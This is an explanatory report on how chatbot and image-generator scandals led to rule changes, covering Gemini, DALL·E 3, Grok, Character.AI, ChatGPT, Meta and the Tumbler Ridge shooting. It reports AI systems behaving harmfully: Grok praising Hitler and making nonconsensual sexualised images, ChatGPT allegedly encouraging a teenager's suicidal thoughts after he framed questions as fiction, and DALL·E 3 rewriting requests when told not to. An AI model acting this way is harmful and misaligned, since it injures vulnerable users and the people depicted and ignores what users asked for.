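Gemini had stopped generating pictures of people by the time researchers could test it, so the measurements come from other generators. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of 756 groups of people who took part in historical events, with and without an instruction to be diverse. They used Wikipedia to establish the real participants' race or sex, and software to classify the faces in the pictures. The instructions reduced factual accuracy by 11% on average.

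For each picture DALL·E 3 made, the researchers checked which of seven racial groups appeared and whether each should have been there. DALL·E 3 got about 65% of these judgments right without a diversity instruction and about 56% with one, so the instruction lowered accuracy that was already poor. When a program looked up the event first and added the facts to the request, accuracy rose to about 69%, even with the diversity instruction still there. The software that guesses race from a drawn face also makes mistakes, so the differences between these scores are more reliable than the scores themselves.

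This suggests that Google could have kept showing a variety of football players without generating images of black Nazis. Dave Willner, who drafted Facebook's early rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. He thought Google's staff probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

Corrections also went too far on ordinary requests. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, asked four generators for 50 pictures of each of 30 occupations. Two versions of Stable Diffusion drew only men as chief executives, and Meta's Emu drew 98% men. DALL·E 3 drew 78% women, and more women than men in 28 of the 30 occupations. Women were 73% of its pilots, against about 6% in the survey of real pilots the paper cites. When asked for "a doctor", DALL·E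 3 rewrote the request to specify a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic, and it kept rewriting requests even when told not to.

Yet Baum and Villasenor, testing DALL·E 3 at about the same time, asked for "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 young white men in business clothes. The phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger the extra diversity. "A group of rich people" often produced a mixed crowd, while "rich people" did not. The correction was therefore too strong for some wordings and absent for others, as one might expect if the company had added it request by request in response to complaints.

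It is unclear how much harm any of this did. No one has shown that a picture of a black Viking harmed anyone. The case that stereotyped pictures do harm is somewhat stronger, because people presumably ask for doctors and executives far more often than for Founding Fathers, and such pictures may affect which jobs young people think are open to them. But nobody has estimated that effect for image generators in a way that could be used to set a rule. DALL·E's female pilots caused no scandal, but the Gemini pictures did because each one was obviously false and confirmed what many conservatives already believed about Google.

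### What Google changed

In a memo reported by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Gemini's results were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google suspended all of Gemini's pictures of people for six months, which was a crude way to stop some false ones. It had used the same kind of remedy in 2015, after its photo software labelled some black people as gorillas. According to Quartz, Google blocked the labels "gorilla", "monkey" and "chimp" instead of training the software to tell the difference.

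Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again in late August 2024, at first for paying users writing in English, with a new model called Imagen 3. *New in Gemini* mentioned technical improvements, better tests and "clear product principles". It listed limits on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. None of these limits concerns historical accuracy, the issue in the February scandal. Google presumably addressed that issue in the training, the tests and the hidden instructions, which users can't see.

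### The order against "woke AI"

The pictures remained a political issue. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings". The order does not name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* linked the examples to Gemini and to Meta's Imagine, which had also drawn a diverse set of Founding Fathers.

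Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles. One is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy. The other is ideological neutrality, meaning developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order allows exceptions for national security systems. The order does not restrict what companies sell to the public, though a company that wants government contracts may find it simpler to maintain one model for all its customers.

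The order's text in the Federal Register attributes the pictures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", DEI being diversity, equity and inclusion. Raghavan did say that Google had tuned the feature. But the instructions Gostev found, like OpenAI's technique, rewrote the user's request before the model drew anything, and a rule about training would not cover that. The order partly addresses this by letting developers show their neutrality by disclosing, for instance, a system prompt. Its lead example is also from an image generator, although it sets conditions for language models. Google had apologised for the pictures and withdrawn them 17 months earlier, so the order was not needed to stop them.

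The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until the following March to update their purchasing policies. The guidance mostly calls for documents. Agencies must get a vendor's acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its limits, and a way for users to report output that breaks the principles. The guidance sets no minimum score on a test of political bias. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would add the principles to its AI contracts.

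OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of their models' political bias in the autumn of 2025. Trump's order may have encouraged them to do so, but the timing alone does not show that it did, and both companies had been working on political neutrality before he signed it. If it did, the events that began with complaints about white male executives had by then affected how chatbots answer questions about abortion and taxes.

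### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk had promoted Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI runs on X, as the alternative to "woke" AI. Its 2025 scandals came from instructions given to the chatbot, and they are unusually easy to date.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users who had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball and cartoons. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often promoted versions of the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its internal policies but did not name the person who made it.

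xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, require a review before any employee could change them, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. These rules are about who may alter the instructions, and they fit the event closely. They do nothing about what the instructions may contain, so an authorised change could have the same effect as an unauthorised one.

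In early July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok, and xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the new instruction that evening and temporarily stopped Grok from posting text replies on X. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked after Grok insulted President Erdoğan in its replies.

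Many people blamed the line about political correctness in the published prompts, but on 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. It said an update to the software around the model had accidentally added old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said it had tested them one at a time and identified the lines responsible. These included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human, which led it to answer hateful posts with hateful replies.

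This resembles one of the causes Microsoft gave for Bing's behaviour, that the model copied its users' tone, but xAI had instructed its model to do so. The explanation may be incomplete, because critics pointed to antisemitic replies in threads where nobody had posted anything bigoted first. The episode also showed a weakness in xAI's remedy from May, which was to publish the system prompt. A published prompt is useful only if it includes every instruction the company gives the model, and by xAI's own account this one did not.

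xAI removed the old instructions and restructured the software. A week after the scandal it had to edit the prompt again, because the new model, Grok 4, had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The new wording told it to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. As with Tay, nobody measured any injury from the posts. They reached a large audience, however, and they came from an account that many people used to check facts.

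Trump signed the neutrality order two weeks after Grok's posts. In August Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the Office of Management and Budget to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it failed the order's standard. In September the General Services Administration agreed to offer Grok for 42 cents per agency. Grok's praise of Hitler did not stop the deal, even though Gemini's false picture of the Founding Fathers had helped to inspire the order. This is only one decision, but it suggests that political allegiance affected how strictly the government read its own principles.

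### Grok and pictures of real people

In late December 2025, just after X made it easier to edit images with Grok, users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes. The altered picture then appeared publicly beneath her post. The requests multiplied over the new year, and some of the photographs were of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X sued in 2023, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times found 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The estimates differ mainly because the first covers all sexualised images and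 the second covers only those of women.

The figure for children rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. More importantly, the centre did not examine the requests behind the pictures. Its total includes invented people and people who had asked for pictures of themselves, so it doesn't show how many victims there were. The number must still be large. Even if only 1% of the images in the newspaper's lower count showed a real woman without her consent, that would be 18,000 pictures in nine days.

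The people in Grok's altered pictures could identify themselves as victims, unlike anyone harmed by Gemini's images of Vikings. Women described finding altered pictures of themselves under their own posts and being unable to get them removed. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January and said that users had altered a photograph of her taken when she was 14. Exposure and injury are much more closely linked here than in the other episodes, because making such a picture wrongs the person in it, however many people see it.

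The written rules already forbade much of this. xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses, and X banned intimate images shared without consent, but no filter enforced these rules. On 9 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of pictures and tied each request to a name and a payment card, but paying subscribers could still make abusive pictures, and a spokesman for the British prime minister called the change insulting to victims. On 14 January X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block the generation of such pictures where they were illegal.

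The block was incomplete. After the announcement, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to sexualise them, telling it that the person shown had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and with 29 of 43 at the end of the month. By then, the surge of such images posted publicly on X had subsided. X had fixed the public part of the problem but was slower to address the private part, much as YouTube had acted on comments that could be captured in a screenshot before it limited recommendations.

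xAI disabled Grok's antisemitic replies within 16 hours in July, but the pictures of women continued for about two weeks before X announced a general block. Building an image filter may be harder than deleting a sentence from Grok's instructions, but X could have switched the feature off just as quickly. Google did that with Gemini within days, after complaints about historical inaccuracy.

Governments were more active than in any earlier episode. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider criminal inquiry. Britain also rushed to bring into force a law against creating intimate images of adults without their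 consent. Unlike Microsoft in 2016, X faced possible penalties as well as embarrassment. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, so press coverage alone doesn't explain the restrictions of January 2026.

### The three tests applied

The timing of a rule is an unreliable guide to its cause. Microsoft restricted Zo months after Tay, but the developers' account leaves little doubt that Tay was the reason. The Bing limit followed the Times column, but Microsoft had already described the fault, so the column deserves less credit than the timing alone would suggest.

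| Change | Timing | Fit with the event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zo's blocked topics, 2016 | Months after Tay | Good for slurs, but caught harmless remarks | Developers cited Tay |
| DALL·E 2's added diversity, July 2022 | About three months into the preview | Close | OpenAI cited biased images that users had flagged |
| Bing's five-turn limit, February 2023 | One day after the Times transcript | Partial; trouble began at about 15 questions | Microsoft cited long sessions and "a handful of cases" |
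| Gemini's suspension of pictures of people, February 2024 | Within days | Covered the false pictures and everything else | Google named the false pictures |
| Gemini's published limits, August 2024 | Six months later | Poor; none concerns history | Google cited better testing and product principles |
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | 17 months after the pictures | Partial; governs agencies' language models | The order cites the pictures |
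| Grok's published prompts and reviews, May 2025 | One day | Close | xAI cited the unauthorised change |
| Removal of Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Within a day | Close | xAI identified the lines |
| Grok's image restrictions, January 2026 | One to two weeks | Poor for the paywall, close for the later block | X cited its ban on non-consensual nudity; regulators were also investigating |

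## What rules followed the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users invent characters and chat with them, and had become romantically attached to one. Few people knew of his death until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and The New York Times told his story. Unlike the scandals over Tay, Bing and Gemini, which had mostly involved offence and embarrassment, this one involved a death. Garcia and the company disagreed about whether the chatbot had contributed to it.

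### Character.AI gives up teenage chat

Character.AI announced new safeguards on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued. It said it had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line if they typed certain phrases about self-harm. It also promised to make minors less likely to encounter suggestive content, to state more clearly that the characters were not real people, and to alert users who had been on the site for an hour. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls.

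These dates follow the lawsuits rather than the death, which happened eight months before the first lawsuit. The company may not have known about the death for much of that time, and the pop-up suggests that some work had begun before Garcia sued. Still, the service was no more dangerous on 22 October than a week earlier, though far more people had heard about the danger.

A year later, on 29 October 2025, the company went much further and said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day, and lower that limit over the following weeks. Afterwards they could make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and mentioned recent news reports in its announcement.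 It conceded that people were asking how open-ended chat affected teenagers even when the content filters worked perfectly.

Bad press contributed to the ban by the company's own account, but it was hardly the only cause. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes a growing number of lawsuits from families over the previous year. In September, the FTC had ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they judged the effects of companion chatbots on children. Two senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before the company announced its ban. The ban also affected relatively few of the company's users, since it put under-18s at less than 10% of the total.

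Character.AI's ban on chatbot access for users under 18 works only if the company can tell who is under 18. The company combined its own age-estimation software with outside services, and TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reported that it might fall back on facial recognition and identity documents. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but the planned age checks immediately drew questions.

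### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had repeatedly flagged his messages but no one had acted. According to Bloomberg Government's account of the suit, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

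In October the family amended the complaint to add a history of OpenAI's written rules. They said that in 2022 the company instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm. In the Model Spec of May 2024, OpenAI instructed them to stay in the conversation and let the user feel heard. In February 2025 it revised the spec, removing suicide from the list of forbidden topics and asking the models to take extra care instead. The family believes OpenAI wanted to keep people engaged.

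There is a more innocent reason for a rule that tells a model to keep talking. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025), who used to run youth policy at Meta and now advises companies on it, argues that a flat, judgmental refusal can leave a teenager feeling shut out. She adds that teenagers judge from the tone of a refusal whether a system is worth confiding in. Such a rule can be right for a lonely user but disastrous for one who wants help with a plan. If the family has described the documents correctly, OpenAI made this change with little public notice, and it became a scandal only after a death led lawyers to read the old versions.

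OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on the day of the suit. It said it had planned to wait until its next major update, but recent cases had persuaded it to speak sooner. It admitted that its safety training could weaken in long conversations. A week later it set out plans for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was starting to send conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently, and that more than 90 physicians would advise the company. On 16 September, the day Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate committee, OpenAI announced that it would try to predict users' ages.

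OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice, and receive a notification if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. The notification addresses a problem in the Raine case, where Adam's parents found the conversations only after he died. But parents can receive it only if the accounts are linked, and the teenager has to agree to that.

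Age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out widely in January 2026, covers everyone else. Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day it is active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage rules, and an adult who objects can prove their age. Vaishnavi J points out that ChatGPT had no credit card or app store check, so the estimate is the first safeguard. She asks how accurate it has to be, given that it will classify some 13-year-olds as adults.

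In December 2025 OpenAI added a section on under-18s to the Model Spec, which instructs the model to put a teenager's safety ahead of its other goals and to encourage support from people offline. In *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, Curry (2025) links the change to pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents. Vaishnavi J had already concluded that headlines and lawsuits forced the subject onto OpenAI's agenda. The section's timing and its fit with those pressures support both accounts, as does OpenAI's post of 26 August, at least on when the company chose to speak.

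OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) lists the rules in effect in July 2026. Users the system classifies as minors get stronger safeguards on self-harm, graphic violence, viral challenges, body image and romantic roleplay, plus more frequent reminders to take a break. OpenAI also notifies parents if it closes a linked account over violent threats. The company limited information about weapons separately, in October 2026. In the same post, OpenAI rejects Character.AI's solution, comparing it to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18.

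Similar lawsuits pushed OpenAI and Character.AI to act, but they made opposite decisions about banning teenagers, and each decision depended heavily on the company's business. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning or productivity in a given week, so a ban would take a study aid from them and a large future market from the company. Character.AI sold companionship, mostly to adults, so a ban would affect less of its business.

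Teenagers were a minority of the dead in the early cases against OpenAI. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) summarises a plaintiffs' motion covering eight cases, five of them over deaths. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. OpenAI's retraining and its rerouting of sensitive conversations protect adults too, but age prediction, parental controls and the new section of the Model Spec would not have protected the three adults who died.

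### A rule that Meta had approved

On 14 August 2025, twelve days before the Raine suit, Reuters published passages from Meta's internal rules for the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, and its examples of acceptable replies included one admiring an eight-year-old's body. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News.

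Meta's staff had written and approved guidance on how a chatbot should talk to a child, whereas Microsoft did not intend Tay to praise Hitler and Google did not intend its image generator to depict black Nazis. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages an error, inconsistent with its policies. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved them, though somebody can approve 200 pages without reading every example.

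Meta deleted the permission after Reuters sent it questions in early August. Senator Markey, demanding answers from the company in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, wrote that it had not revised the guidelines until the report made them public. Meta says it acted slightly earlier, when it knew the report was coming. Either way, nobody had discovered anything new about how such conversations affect children, so the prospect of exposure is by far the best explanation.

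In April, The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and restricted some of the behaviour, but left the written permission in its rulebook until August. Perhaps a company can dismiss a reporter's transcript as contrived more easily than it can dismiss its own rules.

Meta's deletions were also selective. The document also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta told Reuters that it had not revised other passages the reporters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) asked on behalf of a Senate subcommittee for every draft of the rules and the names of those who had approved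 them. The drafts could show whether anyone had objected.

At the end of August, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm*, 2025). The passages that caused the outcry had concerned romance rather than self-harm, but the Raine suit had been filed three days earlier, so Meta was probably responding to more than one scandal.

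### What OpenAI counted

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. About 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the first two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

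OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, asking clinicians to review them, and searching real traffic for matches. Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in danger, and a detector flags 900 of them along with one in every thousand of the other 999,000. It would flag 1,899 people, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of them would not be in danger.

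OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said it accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It did not publish the rate of false alarms or of missed cases. People who disguise a plan as fiction may also escape detection. The figures don't separate teenagers from adults, and multiplying them by 52 to get a yearly total would count many people more than once.

Above all, the figures show how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many are in distress because of it. The same problem arose with the readers of pro-anorexia blogs. In recent federal surveys, about one in twenty American adults reported having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so some of ChatGPT's 800 million users were bound to mention such thoughts to it.

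OpenAI also reported that its newest model gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. In deliberately hard test conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met the standards, compared with 77% for the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, eleven days before the Raine suit. These scores measure how often replies met OpenAI's own standards, not what happened to users. The clinicians who helped to judge the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

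The scandal seems to be part of the reason this measurement exists. OpenAI already tested new models on suicide and self-harm, and it had studied emotional reliance earlier in 2025. After the suit, it published population estimates and added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the tests required for every new model. OpenAI didn't attribute these changes to the lawsuit. It may well have had internal numbers earlier, in which case the scandal did more to make it publish them than to make it collect them. Publication still matters a lot because the conversations are private and nobody outside the company can count them.

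The company revised the Model Spec at the same time. Under the new wording, models were to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to mental distress, respect users' relationships with other people, and watch for indirect signs of suicidal thinking. The rule on beliefs had little to do with Adam Raine's case, but newspapers had run many stories that summer about chatbots feeding users' delusions.

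### Did the chatbots contribute to the deaths?

OpenAI told the court in November 2025, in response to the Raines, that Adam's full chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that he had got around ChatGPT's warnings by presenting his questions as research for a character, and that its terms forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm.

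Both sides' main facts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still say something dangerous in between. Adam's history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made no difference, and the safeguards exist for people with such a history. The argument that he breached the terms of use is weaker, because a 16-year-old in crisis is unlikely to read them.

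A later case may be harder for OpenAI to defend. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The group alleges that he had no history of mental illness, that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These claims come from one side, and many people who die by suicide have no diagnosis. But if the evidence supports the claims, OpenAI can't argue that he had been at risk for years, as it did with Adam Raine.

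Courts have mostly ruled on whether the cases may go ahead. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The first prominent case therefore ended without a finding on whether the chatbot caused the death.

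A California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but the ruling was about how the suit overlapped with state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). By July the number of suits had grown to about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the California judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

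Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Their main charge is that the company falsely presented its products as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can often win a deception claim without proving that the product caused any one death, so these suits could succeed and leave the question of cause unanswered. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a suicide.

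Research hasn't settled whether chatbots cause harm. On the day the Raine suit was filed, researchers at the RAND Corporation published a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked each chatbot 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the replies with clinicians' ratings of the risk in each question. ChatGPT and Claude generally answered the least risky questions and declined the riskiest, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. That inconsistency is a fault in the products, but the test didn't measure its effect on users.

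Surveys and medical records give more direct evidence about users. In a survey published in November 2025, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those found it helpful. This is a reason for caution about bans, although users who feel helped are not necessarily safer. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. It could also be lower, because some patients may have used chatbots more as a result of getting worse.

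Individual deaths can't fill the gap, for an arithmetical reason. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die at the same rate, the yearly number among 800 million of them is

**800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000**

even if the chatbot has no effect at all. Some of those people will have discussed their plans with it. If it raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent as many. Nobody has a study that could detect either change. A chat log can prove that a reply was reckless, which is reason enough to fix the model, but it can't tell anyone the sign of the total.

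### From promises to statutes

Legislators did not wait for an answer. California's companion-chatbot act, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it a year earlier, three months after Garcia's suit, and Garcia campaigned for it. The bill was therefore well advanced by the time of the Meta leak and the Raine suit, although both came shortly before the final votes and can only have helped. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, and much of it resembles what companies had already promised:

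| Subject | What a company had adopted | What the California act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Character.AI's alert after an hour (2024) | For known minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| Self-harm | Referrals to crisis lines at Character.AI and OpenAI | A published protocol, including such referrals |
| Sexual content | Meta's ban on romantic conversations with teenagers (August 2025) | For known minors, reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against urging sexual conduct |
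| Figures | OpenAI's voluntary estimates (October 2025) | A yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |

The act is often weaker than the companies' own promises. Its reminders can come a third as often as Character.AI's alert, and its clause on sexual content doesn't clearly forbid the "romantic or sensual" talk that caused the outcry over Meta. Several duties apply only to users the company knows are minors, which gives it some reason not to find out users' ages. But a company can't drop a statutory duty when the pressure fades, as Meta dropped its fact-checking programme, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The act also required something new of OpenAI, whose December 2025 update, Curry noted, did not include the three-hour notices.

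New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. On 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. He feared that the bill would amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced its own ban for minors.

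The yearly count will give the public its first regular figures from more than one company. A rise in a company's count won't necessarily mean that its users are worse off, because a company that gets better at recognising distress will make more referrals.

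## How did the Tumbler Ridge shooting change OpenAI's rules on violence?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police, so the argument after the shooting was about protecting other people from a user. The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had been about what a chatbot told a user in danger.

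### A ban without a police report

OpenAI's software detected her account in June 2025. Human reviewers found that she had broken the usage policy, and the company closed the account. The reviewers decided not to report her because they did not see "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

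The Wall Street Journal revealed the decision after the killings, and by 21 February Bloomberg had also reported it in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, where he and three other ministers met them on 24 February. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reports that the ministers threatened to change the law quickly if the company did not improve how it reported threats. O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting.

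OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, which the ministers had asked for. It also promised to get better at catching banned users who came back, because the attacker had opened a second account that the company found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI would periodically review how sensitive its detection software was to possible violence, direct distressed users to local helplines, and work with the Canadian government on the company's criteria for reporting people.

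There is strong evidence that the scandal led to these promises. They came within a week of the disclosure, and O'Leary wrote that the meeting had shown Canadians expected more action. The police contacts and the work on repeat offenders closely match the event, but the helplines have little to do with the failure that angered the ministers. The pressure did not come only from the press, because the ministers could threaten legislation.

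### The part that came before the headlines

The most important change may not have been a response to the shooting. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" OpenAI had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its referral criteria, and had made the criteria more flexible. She added that under the revised criteria, the company would report the June account if it discovered the account today. Osman's article called the revised criteria OpenAI's new protocols, so a reader could easily have concluded that the company wrote them because of Tumbler Ridge.

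The letter came 16 days after the killings, so work that started several months before the letter also started before the killings. If the criteria were already looser by then, neither the shooting nor the coverage can have caused the loosening. But O'Leary did not date each revision, and some may have come in February. She also had a reason to describe the problem as already fixed, since she was writing to ministers who were threatening a new law. OpenAI appears not to have published the 2025 criteria, which would show whether the loosening came before the shooting.

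If OpenAI had decided by late 2025 that its old test was too strict, as O'Leary's statements suggest, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned but not reported to the police, using the new criteria. She did not say whether it did. Such a review might have alerted the police to the June account before February.

Her claim that OpenAI would now report the account is also easy to make in hindsight. Reviewers who know that the user later killed eight people will find the messages more alarming than reviewers did at the time. A fairer test would mix the shooter's file with those of banned users who never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who did not know the outcomes which ones they would report. OpenAI has not said that it ran such a test.

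### From planning to risk

OpenAI's old threshold for contacting the police required signs of a plan. The new one, published in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) on 28 April, requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI explained that a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. If someone wrote for weeks about wanting to hurt classmates and admired past attackers, but never mentioned a date or a weapon, reviewers would probably only have banned the account under the old test, whereas they could call the police under the new one.

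Facebook's early test for violent threats used a similar list of details so that moderators would reach the same decisions. OpenAI accepted some loss of consistency in its revised test to catch people who don't reveal those details. The revised test therefore depends more on reviewers' judgment, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether reviewers applied it correctly.

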